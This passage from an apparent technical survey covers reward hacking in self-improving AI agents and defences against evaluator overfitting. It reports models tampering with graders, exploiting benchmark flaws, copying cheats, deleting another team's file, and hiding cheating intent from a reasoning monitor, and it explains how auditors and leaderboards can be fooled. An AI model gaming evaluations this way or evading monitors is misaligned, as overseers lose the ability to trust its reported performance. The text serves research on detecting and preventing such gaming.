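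The theorem does not measure the damage, which depends heavily on how well the evaluator detects fakes. If it detects none, the agent in the example could replace every fix with a fake and raise its score to 100%. If it detects 90% of them, the agent's true performance can fall only to about 44% before its score drops below the original 50%.

The result also changes if only a limited set of policies is available. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any finite set containing policies that behave differently, a proxy can be unhackable without matching the true reward exactly. A loop tests only finitely many candidates, but its designer does not know in advance what they will be. Blocking a whole type of behaviour is more practical. In the example, if the agent cannot fake a pass, the evaluator is accurate for everything the agent can still do.

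### How selection can lower true performance

Regressional error makes a gain smaller than it looks, but it doesn't by itself make heavily selected candidates worse than lightly selected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured a case in which more selection did produce worse candidates.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" studied a language model's answers to prompts. Human ratings for every answer would have cost too much, so a reward model (a network that scores answers) with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" reward. Smaller reward models trained on its judgements served as proxies. In best-of-n sampling, the language model wrote n answers and the one with the highest proxy score was chosen. As n grew, the chosen answer's proxy score kept rising, while its true reward rose at first, then levelled off and often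 fell.

The strength of selection is expressed as a KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, the gain in true reward over an unselected answer closely followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at d = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

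| Answers compared (n) | KL | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first 16 answers achieve 90% of the maximum gain, which is reached at 147 answers. Continuing to 60,000 loses a third of that gain. A better proxy, with half the β, doubles the maximum gain and moves the peak to about 24 million answers.

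A self-improvement loop can reach strong selection with few tests because its rounds build on each other. Keeping the best of eight edits corresponds to a KL of 1.20, and ten such rounds add up to about 12. Reaching the same KL by choosing once among complete ten-edit sequences would take about 460,000 sequences, whereas the loop runs only 80 tests. These totals can't predict where an agent's true performance would peak, because the formula for R comes from answers to prompts. Even in that setting, KL wasn't comparable between methods, since reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation.

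Later work has qualified these results. Beirami and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the KL formula is in general an upper bound, which can be far too high when a model has only a few likely answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If errors are independent of true reward and extreme ones are sufficiently rare, strong selection still finds better policies. If extreme errors are more common, it can find policies with huge proxy scores and no gain in true reward. An exploit that turns every failure into a pass is similar to these extreme errors, because few candidates contain it but it raises the score more than any ordinary improvement.

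Using several proxies together can help. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) almost eliminated the decline under best-of-n by penalising answers on which the reward models disagreed, or by using only the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in *Helping or Herding?*, because reward models trained on the same data can share errors.

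### Benchmarks that reward agents for nothing

Many commonly used evaluators have flaws that an agent could exploit. In 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley built an agent to get high scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent scored at or very near 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

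The team blames poor isolation between the agents and the systems that grade them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues sort past incidents into eight recurring types of flaw and turn them into a checklist for benchmark designers. Their tool BenchJack directs coding agents to look for such flaws.

The Berkeley scores show how high an agent can score by deliberately exploiting a benchmark. They don't measure how much of any published score came from cheating. But a self-improvement loop keeps any change that raises the score, so a flaw in the benchmark is a risk even if no ordinary agent has exploited it yet.

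Several of the self-improving agents were developed on SWE-bench Verified. Buntz reports that OpenAI retired the benchmark after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that found information about a codebase's future state in the repository's history. An agent with a better search tool could find answers this way more often, which would raise its score even if it were no better at fixing bugs.

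### How often models cheat

Whether a loop finds a flaw depends partly on the language model that writes and runs the candidates. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes interfered with the code that graded them. METR's report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, puts o3's cheating rate at about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and under 1% on a broader set of tasks. On RE-Bench, o3 could usually see the scoring function, and it cheated in every run of some tasks.

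Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures, covering 20 models in December 2026. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Four of the results in the table come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, which took them from the tracker, and the rest come directly from the tracker.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
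| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than exploiting a grader. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI labs but pays for the public tests itself (Gray Swan, 2026).

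The rates depend on the kind of cheating each test encourages. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate, compared with 78% for Grok and 75% for Gemini. Mantas Mazeika, a co-creator of the benchmark, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating, though an explicit instruction did not protect the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

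Evidence is also mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. NIST cites tests with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more, but some of the most capable models in Gray Swan's tests have the lowest cheating rates. Rogero (2026) warns in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. The proposer in a self-improvement loop may get stuck once the easy improvements run out.

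### What selection adds

When an ordinary agent cheats on a task, the damage may end with that task. In a self-improvement loop, an exploit can become part of the harness, where it affects every later task and passes to every descendant.

Selection also makes rare exploits matter. Suppose each new candidate has a 0.8% chance of containing an exploit. Over 80 rounds, the chance that at least one candidate contains it is

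1 − 0.992⁸⁰ ≈ 0.47

At 8% per candidate, the chance is about 99.9%. These probabilities are based on Gray Swan's figures only for illustration, since cheating on a task is different from writing an exploit into a harness. But the loop needs to find an exploit only once, because the inflated score will keep the candidate with the exploit in the search.

Later edits can then build on the exploit. If a harness fakes passes on one type of task, the proposer no longer receives failures of that type to repair. The proposer may also extend the trick to other tasks. Real improvements become harder to detect too, because a tool that fixes bugs cannot raise the score on tasks already counted as solved.

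In Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a second agent reads each program that passes evaluation and judges whether it really addresses the problem. Vesper does not let flagged programs become parents. A false alarm can therefore end a promising line of development, and an exploit that the second agent misses can still spread.

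Cheating can fall even when agents are selected on a score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* tested evolved agents on writing fast code for graphics processors, a type of task not used in the search. The agents cheated less as self-improvement went on, and a human-designed agent cheated at a rate of 39% in the same test. The self-improvement loop used one signal to guide an agent's work on a task and a separate grade to select agents. This separation may have made exploits less useful for survival, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

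### Copying between agents

An exploit can also spread without inheritance if agents see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem had one faulty test that a correct solution always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to report any task they could not complete.

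In Vaid's team experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the shared record labelled as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Most agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, and the effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Labelling a cheat as accepted or rejected affected whether later agents copied it, but rejection did not always stop them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission, while the code provides a method that works. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

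Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' work. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12% over the same period. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The evidence on whether agents keep cheating is less clear. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation than agents that had not (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

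Vaid did not study an evolving archive. The models and harnesses stayed fixed, and the planted cheats and faulty tests made copying easy to observe. But several self-improvement systems show the proposer earlier programs or logs. In these systems, barring a cheating program from becoming a parent may not stop the cheat from spreading if the proposer can still read its code. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop it.

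### Auditing the edits

A person can catch an exploit by reading each change, as happened with agent 114, but this is slow when changes are long and frequent. Several groups therefore use language models as auditors. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language-model judge was very effective at recognising clear cases of cheating on programming problems, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Harness edits are harder to judge because two tampered lines may be among hundreds of useful ones.

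Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, measured how well models find lines that tamper with the harness. They took real changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows, and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits at the same places. One edit in each pair tampered with the harness, for example by overwriting a recorded score, and the other served a similar purpose legitimately. The auditing model saw the whole change and had to identify the tampered lines.

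| Auditor | Tampering edits found | Harmless inserted edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120.40 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

The best auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed about one tampering edit in eight, and it may have had an advantage because it had written the edits it was looking for. The trained Qwen model found nearly as many, but only by flagging most of the harmless edits too. Auditors did better when the researchers pointed them to the relevant lines. With this help, Claude Opus 5 judged 90.4% of cases correctly.

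Wang, Zhang and Shao next ran GPT-5.6 Luna on the published records of five systems: the three above, plus ADAS, which designs agents automatically, and ScientistOne, a research system whose agents edit their workspaces rather than their own harness.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings inherited by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
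| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

These rates are hard to reconcile with Sakana AI's statement that the changes in its experiments focused solely on coding ability. The difference is partly due to definition, because Wang, Zhang and Shao count any edit that breaks an obligation, such as keeping complete records or naming the correct source of a result, even if it doesn't raise the score. Many findings could therefore be ordinary bugs.

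Others may be false alarms, because the researchers checked only a sample of the findings by hand. If Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits in real changes, a change with ten such edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false finding. The actual rate could be lower, because the harmless edits in the test were deliberately similar to tampering.

The auditor placed 59% of the HyperAgents findings in code that evaluates results, but the agents could not change the official evaluation in the main experiments. Many of these findings may be edits to checks that the agents ran for themselves, and such edits need not have affected selection.

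In the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents, some edits from the first ten rounds remained in the final best agents after 80 to 100 rounds. This shows that such loops do not reliably remove faulty edits. It does not prove that the edits helped those agents win, because a harmless bug can survive just as long if nobody removes it.

An auditor can examine more than the edit. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models improve harnesses, gives the proposer access to expected answers to diagnose failures. It uses a language model to audit the full record of every run for attempts to evade the restrictions on looking things up, because searching for fixed patterns was unreliable. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) proposed making the agent review its own work at random moments or after a large jump in score. The score trigger would have flagged agent 114, but a gradual exploit might avoid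 it.

Repeated attempts also make tampering more likely to get past an auditor that decides which changes a loop may adopt. If the proposer writes eight tampering edits during a run and the auditor catches each with probability 86.7%, at least one gets through 68% of the time. At GPT-5.6 Luna's detection rate of 74.9%, this rises to 90%. These calculations assume that misses are independent, but an auditor that overlooks one kind of tampering will probably overlook it again, and selection will favour that kind.

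Training can produce the same effect. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and the monitor's verdict formed part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping one audit out of the loop and using it only to check the version the search finally selects.

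## Held-out, sealed and altered evaluations

An audit outside the loop stays useful only while nobody uses its results to steer the search. A held-out set of test tasks, which the proposer cannot see, likewise loses some of its value each time its scores influence the search.

### Separate tasks for feedback, selection and measurement

A self-improvement loop needs tasks for feedback, for selection and for one final measurement. With 300 tasks, a developer might let the proposer read the logs from 150, use another 100 to decide which candidates to adopt, and save the last 50 until the search is over. Scores on the first 150 tend to be too high because the proposer wrote its edits in response to them. Scores on the next 100 are subject to the winner's curse. The last 50 did not influence the search, so they give a fair estimate for the final agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues divided Terminal-Bench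 this way.

The final set can serve this purpose only once. If a disappointing result leads the developer to change some settings and rerun the search, the final set has influenced the choice of settings and has become a selection set.

Keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent this, because scores alone reveal information about the answers. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt describe the majority-vote trick from the section on repeated testing as an attack on competition leaderboards. With k random submissions and n hidden answers, the false advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n). On a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, an attacker who has never seen a question can score about 61% after 1,000 random submissions.

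### Thresholdout: confirming what the developer already knows

One defence is to release less information. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. Applied to a self-improving agent, it would handle each candidate as follows:

1. Calculate the candidate's score on the development tasks and on the held-out tasks.
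2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold T, plus some random noise, return the development score.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out score with random noise added, and subtract one from a budget B.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose T is five percentage points. A candidate solves 62% of the development tasks and 60% of the held-out tasks, so Thresholdout will probably return 62%. The proposer already had that number, so the result reveals only that the held-out score is close to it. Another candidate has memorised details of the development tasks and solves 70% of them, but only 60% of the held-out tasks. Thresholdout will probably return a figure near 60% and deduct from the budget.

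The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Here the noise hides the influence of any one held-out task. Replacing a task would barely change the probability of each possible answer, so the proposer cannot learn enough about individual tasks to fit them.

The guarantee needs a lot of data. If a developer fixed 100 candidates in advance, about 415 tasks would be enough to estimate all their scores to within ten points with 95% confidence. If the 100 candidates depend on earlier answers and the budget is ten, the theorem by Dwork and colleagues requires nearly 14 million tasks. They chose simple constants over tight ones, so the method may work with far fewer, but the theorem guarantees nothing for a loop with 200 tasks. Such a loop would also waste its budget. With a threshold of one point, which they mention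 as an example, ordinary sampling error on 200 tasks would use up budget on most candidates that had not overfitted.

The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of overfitted candidates it can handle grows only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out this limit.

Dwork and colleagues' second method, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no to questions such as "Has this candidate overfitted?" and stops after a set number of yeses. With 50 questions and at most three yeses, there are at most 20,876 possible histories of answers. If a question fixed in advance has a one-in-ten-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of a false alarm after any of those histories is at most about one in 480. REUSE later counted histories of accepted changes in a similar way.

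### The Ladder: reporting only clear improvements

The Ladder gives the participant a new score only when a submission beats the best reported score by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. Suppose the best reported score is 50% and the step is five points. A candidate that solves 52% gets a score of 50%, the same as one that solves 30%. A candidate that solves 56% raises the reported score to 55%, and the next one has to exceed 60%.

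With a five-point step, the reported score can rise only about 20 times, however many candidates the proposer submits. This limits the number of possible score histories and therefore how much the proposer can learn from them. By Blum and Hardt's formula, keeping the reported best score within ten points of the true best requires about 40,000 test examples for 100 submissions and 61,000 for 10,000. A hundred times as many submissions therefore requires only about 50% more examples, but even 40,000 is far more than most agent benchmarks have.

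A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step from the data. It requires a lead of one standard error in a paired comparison. If two agents differ on 20 of 100 tasks, the new one has to be at least five tasks ahead. The significance level is about 15%, which is lenient. They call the test a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated use.

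In their simulations with 4,000 hidden answers, the majority-vote attack badly distorted an ordinary leaderboard but had little effect on the Ladder. They then replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition. The Ladder swapped only a few neighbouring places in the top ten, and none of the differences were statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder changes little in a ranking that is already reliable. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the theorem and the simulated attack.

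### When agents write their own tests

Many jobs have no ready-made tests, so a self-improving agent may have to write its own. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave language models a weak program for playing an Atari game and a file of tests, and let them edit both for ten rounds. A hidden evaluation then ran the final program for 30 episodes under altered conditions, such as the game sometimes repeating an action.

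All 35 combinations of seven models and five games ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the final programs did worse than random play. Six of these were for Pong, where they scored −21, the lowest possible, compared with −20.7 for random play, so the difference means little. Among the other nine, GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest had a perfect self-score but earned zero points, while random play earned 68.4. The hidden conditions account for some of the gap between self-scores and actual play, since the models could not see them when writing their tests.

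Some models never found a good strategy, and others found one and then overwrote it. On Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while passing nearly all its own tests throughout.

Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker agents tend to destroy useful strategies, while stronger agents are more stable but misjudge how well their programs will do under the hidden conditions. The Breakout results don't split as clearly by agent strength. In one comparison, GPT-5.5's program lost 9.5 points from its peak, more than any other model's except Gemini-3-Flash's. MiniMax-M2.7's program lost only 2.3 points, but it had never scored above 3.6.

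### SEAL: one outside decision per round

Guo and colleagues' remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). The agent still writes tests and uses them for debugging, but they no longer decide what the loop adopts. After checking that a candidate is valid, SEAL runs it and the incumbent on hidden games that the agent did not write and cannot inspect. If b is the incumbent's average score and c is the candidate's, SEAL accepts the candidate when

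c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ × |b|)

Here δ_min and ρ set the largest drop allowed. If SEAL rejects the candidate, it restores both the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change.

The rule blocks clear losses but does not require a gain. It also measures each loss from the incumbent, so small losses can add up. If ρ were 10%, ten accepted 10% drops would take a program from 20 points to 7.

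The table shows average final scores on Breakout over three runs. The self-test gate also restores the old version after a rejection, but it uses the agent's own tests to accept or reject the new one.

| Model | No protection | Self-test gate | SEAL | SEAL with audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
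| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Two other rules were meant to improve the self-written tests without outside help. One let the agent change its tests only to make them stricter, and the other required each candidate to beat a trivial program. Both did worse than no protection for four of the six models.

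SEAL did best or tied for best with every model, but the methods in this table did not all test the same number of candidates. When Guo and colleagues equalised the number for four models, the average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with SEAL. The self-test gate achieved about 80% of SEAL's gain, which suggests that much of the benefit came from restoring old versions. In the main table, however, the self-test gate did no better on average than no protection, so it is unclear how much the outside audit adds.

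The only outside information the agent needed was one accept-or-reject decision per round, or ten in a normal run. Also revealing the audit scores lowered the average for five of the six models and raised it for none, which supports giving only the decision, as REUSE also does. But results varied widely between runs. For example, Doubao's average of 35.1 under SEAL has a half-range of 26 points. The audit was a small, fixed set of hidden games, and these comparisons did not vary its size, so they cannot show how small an audit could be and still work.

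On three other games, SEAL finished ahead in nine of 12 comparisons, tied in two and lost one. In a longer Breakout run, SEAL accepted a second version because the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, but the hidden evaluation score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, which prevented further losses but left the agent below its earlier level.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any acceptance rule that relies only on evidence the agent can see. If α is the chance of rejecting a harmless candidate and β the chance of accepting a harmful one, then

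α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the evidence differs between harmless and harmful candidates. Suppose the only evidence is whether a candidate passes the self-tests, and 95% of harmless candidates and 90% of harmful ones pass. TV is then 0.05, so a rule that rejects only 5% of harmless candidates must accept at least 90% of harmful ones. An outside audit helps only if its results differ more between harmless and harmful candidates than the self-test results do.

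### Counting losses as well as gains

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) proposes a reward for systems that learn to predict data. The reward for each update is the decrease in prediction error on a fixed, sealed set. It is "signed" because an update that increases the error earns a negative reward. "Compression" is in the title because a better predictor can encode the same data in fewer bits.

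If the error after update t is Eₜ, the total reward after T updates is

(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_T−1 − E_T) = E₀ − E_T

The intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added up. A system whose error goes from 3 to 2, back to 3 and down to 2 again earns 1 in total. If the reward ignored increases in error, the system would earn 2 and could keep earning by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing. In an experiment with such cycles, the reward that ignored increases added up to 1.42, although the system had become slightly worse.

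On a finite set, measured progress can exceed true progress by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between measured and true error for any model the system can reach. This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, because progress depends only on the first and last errors. But Δ depends on capacity (see the section on editable parts) and can be large. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on an audit set of 24 examples, its measured error fell by 2.39 while its true error rose by 1.50.

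They also attacked an audit set of 200 examples with 8,000 queries that returned only scores. Measured progress exceeded true progress by 3.24, compared with a limit of 1.64 for 8,000 models fixed in advance. The excess was zero when scores were released through the Ladder, rounded, or released only once at the end. Testing each query on a fresh random part of the set reduced the excess from 3.24 to 1.37, which is below the limit but still large on a scale where the error cannot exceed about 4.6.

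The claim of resistance to gaming is therefore true in a narrow sense. A system can't gain net reward by going in circles, but the same holds for any score on a fixed set if the loop counts losses. The reward doesn't stop a system from fitting the set unless something else limits capacity or feedback. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that it also doesn't help if the audit measures the wrong thing.

### Shortcuts that every task shares

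None of these methods will expose a candidate that relies on a shortcut if the shortcut also works on the held-out tasks. Suppose that in every task of a software benchmark, the file with the bug comes first in the directory listing. A harness that always edits the first file will do well on the development, selection and final tasks but fail on ordinary repositories.

OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents, could allow what *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark-wide shortcut. In its text files, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as "in millions of dollars", come immediately before a table, so a harness could learn to look for units only there.

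The CHASE method changes how a benchmark presents its tasks. It may rename files, reorder search results or alter the format of a tool's output, but it keeps the questions, answers, documents and scoring the same. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice test is a familiar change of this kind.

A change of format can make a benchmark harder for every agent, so CHASE compares gains instead of raw scores:

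gain = score of the evolved harness − score of the initial harness

lost gain = gain on the released benchmark − gain on the altered benchmark

If the evolved harness beats the baseline harness by ten points on the released benchmark and by three on the altered one, the lost gain is seven points. If both harnesses score lower on the altered benchmark by the same amount, the lost gain is zero.

### One round of CHASE

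Zhu and colleagues divided 246 OfficeQA questions into 49 for the proposer, 49 for finding harmful format changes, 24 for confirming them in each of three rounds, and 76 for the final test. A second language model, the Challenger, looked for changes that would wipe out the current harness's gain.

In the first round, the proposer told the agent to keep track of units and broadened its searches. The new harness gained 8.16 points on the proposer's questions. The Challenger flagged that the harness might rely on the usual position of units and notes, and suggested collecting them before each table. But the code that ran only moved the text of each search result into a differently named field, without reordering the text.

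Automatic checks confirmed that the questions, answers and available information had not changed. On the proposer's questions, the first harness's gain of 8.16 points became a loss of 5.10. The lost gain was 7.14 points on the Challenger's questions and 14 points on the 24 new ones, where confirmation required 7.5. CHASE therefore added the altered format to its archive, and later harnesses could lose at most five points of gain under that format.

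The harness was clearly sensitive to the format, but the Challenger's explanation is doubtful. A brittle instruction can fail under a new format without being a shortcut, and the harness's average score did not change further when Zhu and colleagues later also moved the units and notes.

In the second round, CHASE rejected every candidate and went back to the initial harness. One rejected candidate gained 15.31 points on the released format and 9.18 on the altered one. The difference, a lost gain of 6.12 points, exceeded the limit by two runs out of 98. The harness that CHASE accepted in the third round gained 4.08 points on the released format and nothing on the altered one. A limit on lost gain can thus reject a harness that does better on both formats than one it accepts. A rule that maximised the smaller of the two gains would have kept the rejected candidate.

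### Results on altered benchmarks

Syn-Ledger is an artificial benchmark in which the agent has to find figures in two of 12 documents and do a calculation. Zhu and colleagues planted five clues, such as short file names and early positions in the search results, each of which applied to seven in eight of the relevant documents. Because they knew all the clues, they could also build a version without them. SWE-Bench Pro consists of real programming tasks, and its altered version put tags around each problem description and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output.

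HarnessEvolve, the main comparison method, tests its edits on held-out tasks but doesn't change the format. Scores in the table are percentages, and the last three columns are in percentage points. Differences of 0.01 come from rounding.

| Benchmark and harness | Released score | Altered score | Released gain | Altered gain | Lost gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Ledger, initial | 81.89 | 15.22 | | | |
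| Syn-Ledger, HarnessEvolve | 93.59 | 18.27 | 11.70 | 3.04 | 8.65 |
| Syn-Ledger, CHASE | 87.18 | 38.30 | 5.29 | 23.08 | −17.79 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, initial | 56.19 | 57.14 | | | |
| SWE-Bench Pro, HarnessEvolve | 64.76 | 60.95 | 8.57 | 3.81 | 4.76 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, CHASE | 67.62 | 67.62 | 11.43 | 10.48 | 0.95 |

The Syn-Ledger result is strong evidence that testing on held-out tasks can miss a shared shortcut. HarnessEvolve had the best score on 208 unseen tasks, but most of its gain disappeared without the clues. CHASE led it by 20 points on the altered version, with a 95% interval of 15 to 25. That interval covers only variation between tasks, and results might vary more across repeated searches. CHASE still failed on more than 60% of the altered tasks.

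The SWE-Bench Pro result is much weaker because it rests on 21 tasks, with five runs each. The 4.76 points of gain that HarnessEvolve lost equal five runs out of 105, and the intervals for its differences from CHASE include zero. In the search, the format change also increased an earlier harness's gain by 16 points on the ten tasks that the Challenger used, but reduced it by 16 points on the ten confirmation tasks.

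The scores on OfficeQA's 76 final questions were too close to separate CHASE from HarnessEvolve or the initial harness. CHASE used 689 million tokens for search and selection, compared with 574 million for HarnessEvolve and 283 million for HarnessCompass.

### Leaks and small sealed sets

Altering a benchmark's format can close a known leak. For example, Zhu and colleagues note that deleting the future commits that leaked fixes in SWE-bench Verified removes the shortcut without changing the task. Deleting them doesn't help if the language model saw the fix in training. New tasks can help with that, but their scores can't be compared with old ones. CHASE avoids this problem by leaving the released benchmark unchanged and reporting results on altered versions alongside it.

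Small sealed sets give imprecise results even when nothing leaks. CHASE's score of 68.86% on the 76 OfficeQA questions has a 95% interval from 59% to 78%. Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much of the gain would disappear without any shortcuts, provided the changes in the archive can together remove them all. With 76 questions and two formats, the allowance for sampling error in that limit is 73 points at 97.5% confidence, so the limit is almost uninformative.

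### Revising the evaluator

Even a well-protected test stops being useful when most candidates pass it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found that long searches against a fixed evaluator stalled because the strong candidates looked about the same. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the evaluator along with the agents. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and uses AI reviewers as evaluators for work such as research papers.

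Changing the evaluator at will would make scores impossible to compare, so the system keeps it fixed between checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the system tests the current evaluator and new ones on a fixed set of examples with known answers. A new evaluator replaces the current one only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher. The system then erases every score the old evaluator gave and tests some of the agents again. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking.

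Retesting agents takes a lot of compute, so each gap between checkpoints is twice as long as the last. A search of 1,000 steps has only ten checkpoints, and the total compute for retesting grows in proportion to the length of the search.

Iacob and colleagues compared the resulting paper-writing agents with one from a search that used a fixed evaluator. The two searches used similar resources. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the new agents' papers and 21.8% of the other agent's. One of the reviewers came from the Red Queen system, but the lead doesn't depend on it, since the figures without that reviewer are 42.0% and 25.7%. Acceptance by AI reviewers is only a proxy for good research, though, and Iacob and colleagues found that such reviewers could accept AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. They trained later reviewers to catch the AI-written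 papers that earlier reviewers had accepted.

Results on mathematical proofs were mixed. The best evolved agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people, but it earned full marks on fewer problems (48.3% against 55.0%).

The fixed examples keep the evaluator from drifting, but Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that they also limit it to what those examples can measure. The system uses the same examples to select evaluators at every checkpoint, so an evaluator can win through luck on them, just as an agent can win through luck on its tasks. The cautious estimate and the small number of checkpoints reduce that risk, but measuring the remaining risk would require a second set of known answers that no checkpoint had used.

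## Selecting on several criteria

A sound evaluator still leaves a developer to decide how much a few more solved tasks are worth, and how many old abilities an agent may lose while gaining new ones. Suppose a coding agent has produced three candidates with these results:

| Candidate | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Old tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | $1.80 | 6% |
| B | 58% | $0.60 | 4% |
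| C | 55% | $0.90 | 0% |

"Old tasks lost" is the share of the incumbent's solved tasks that the candidate fails.

### Weighted sums

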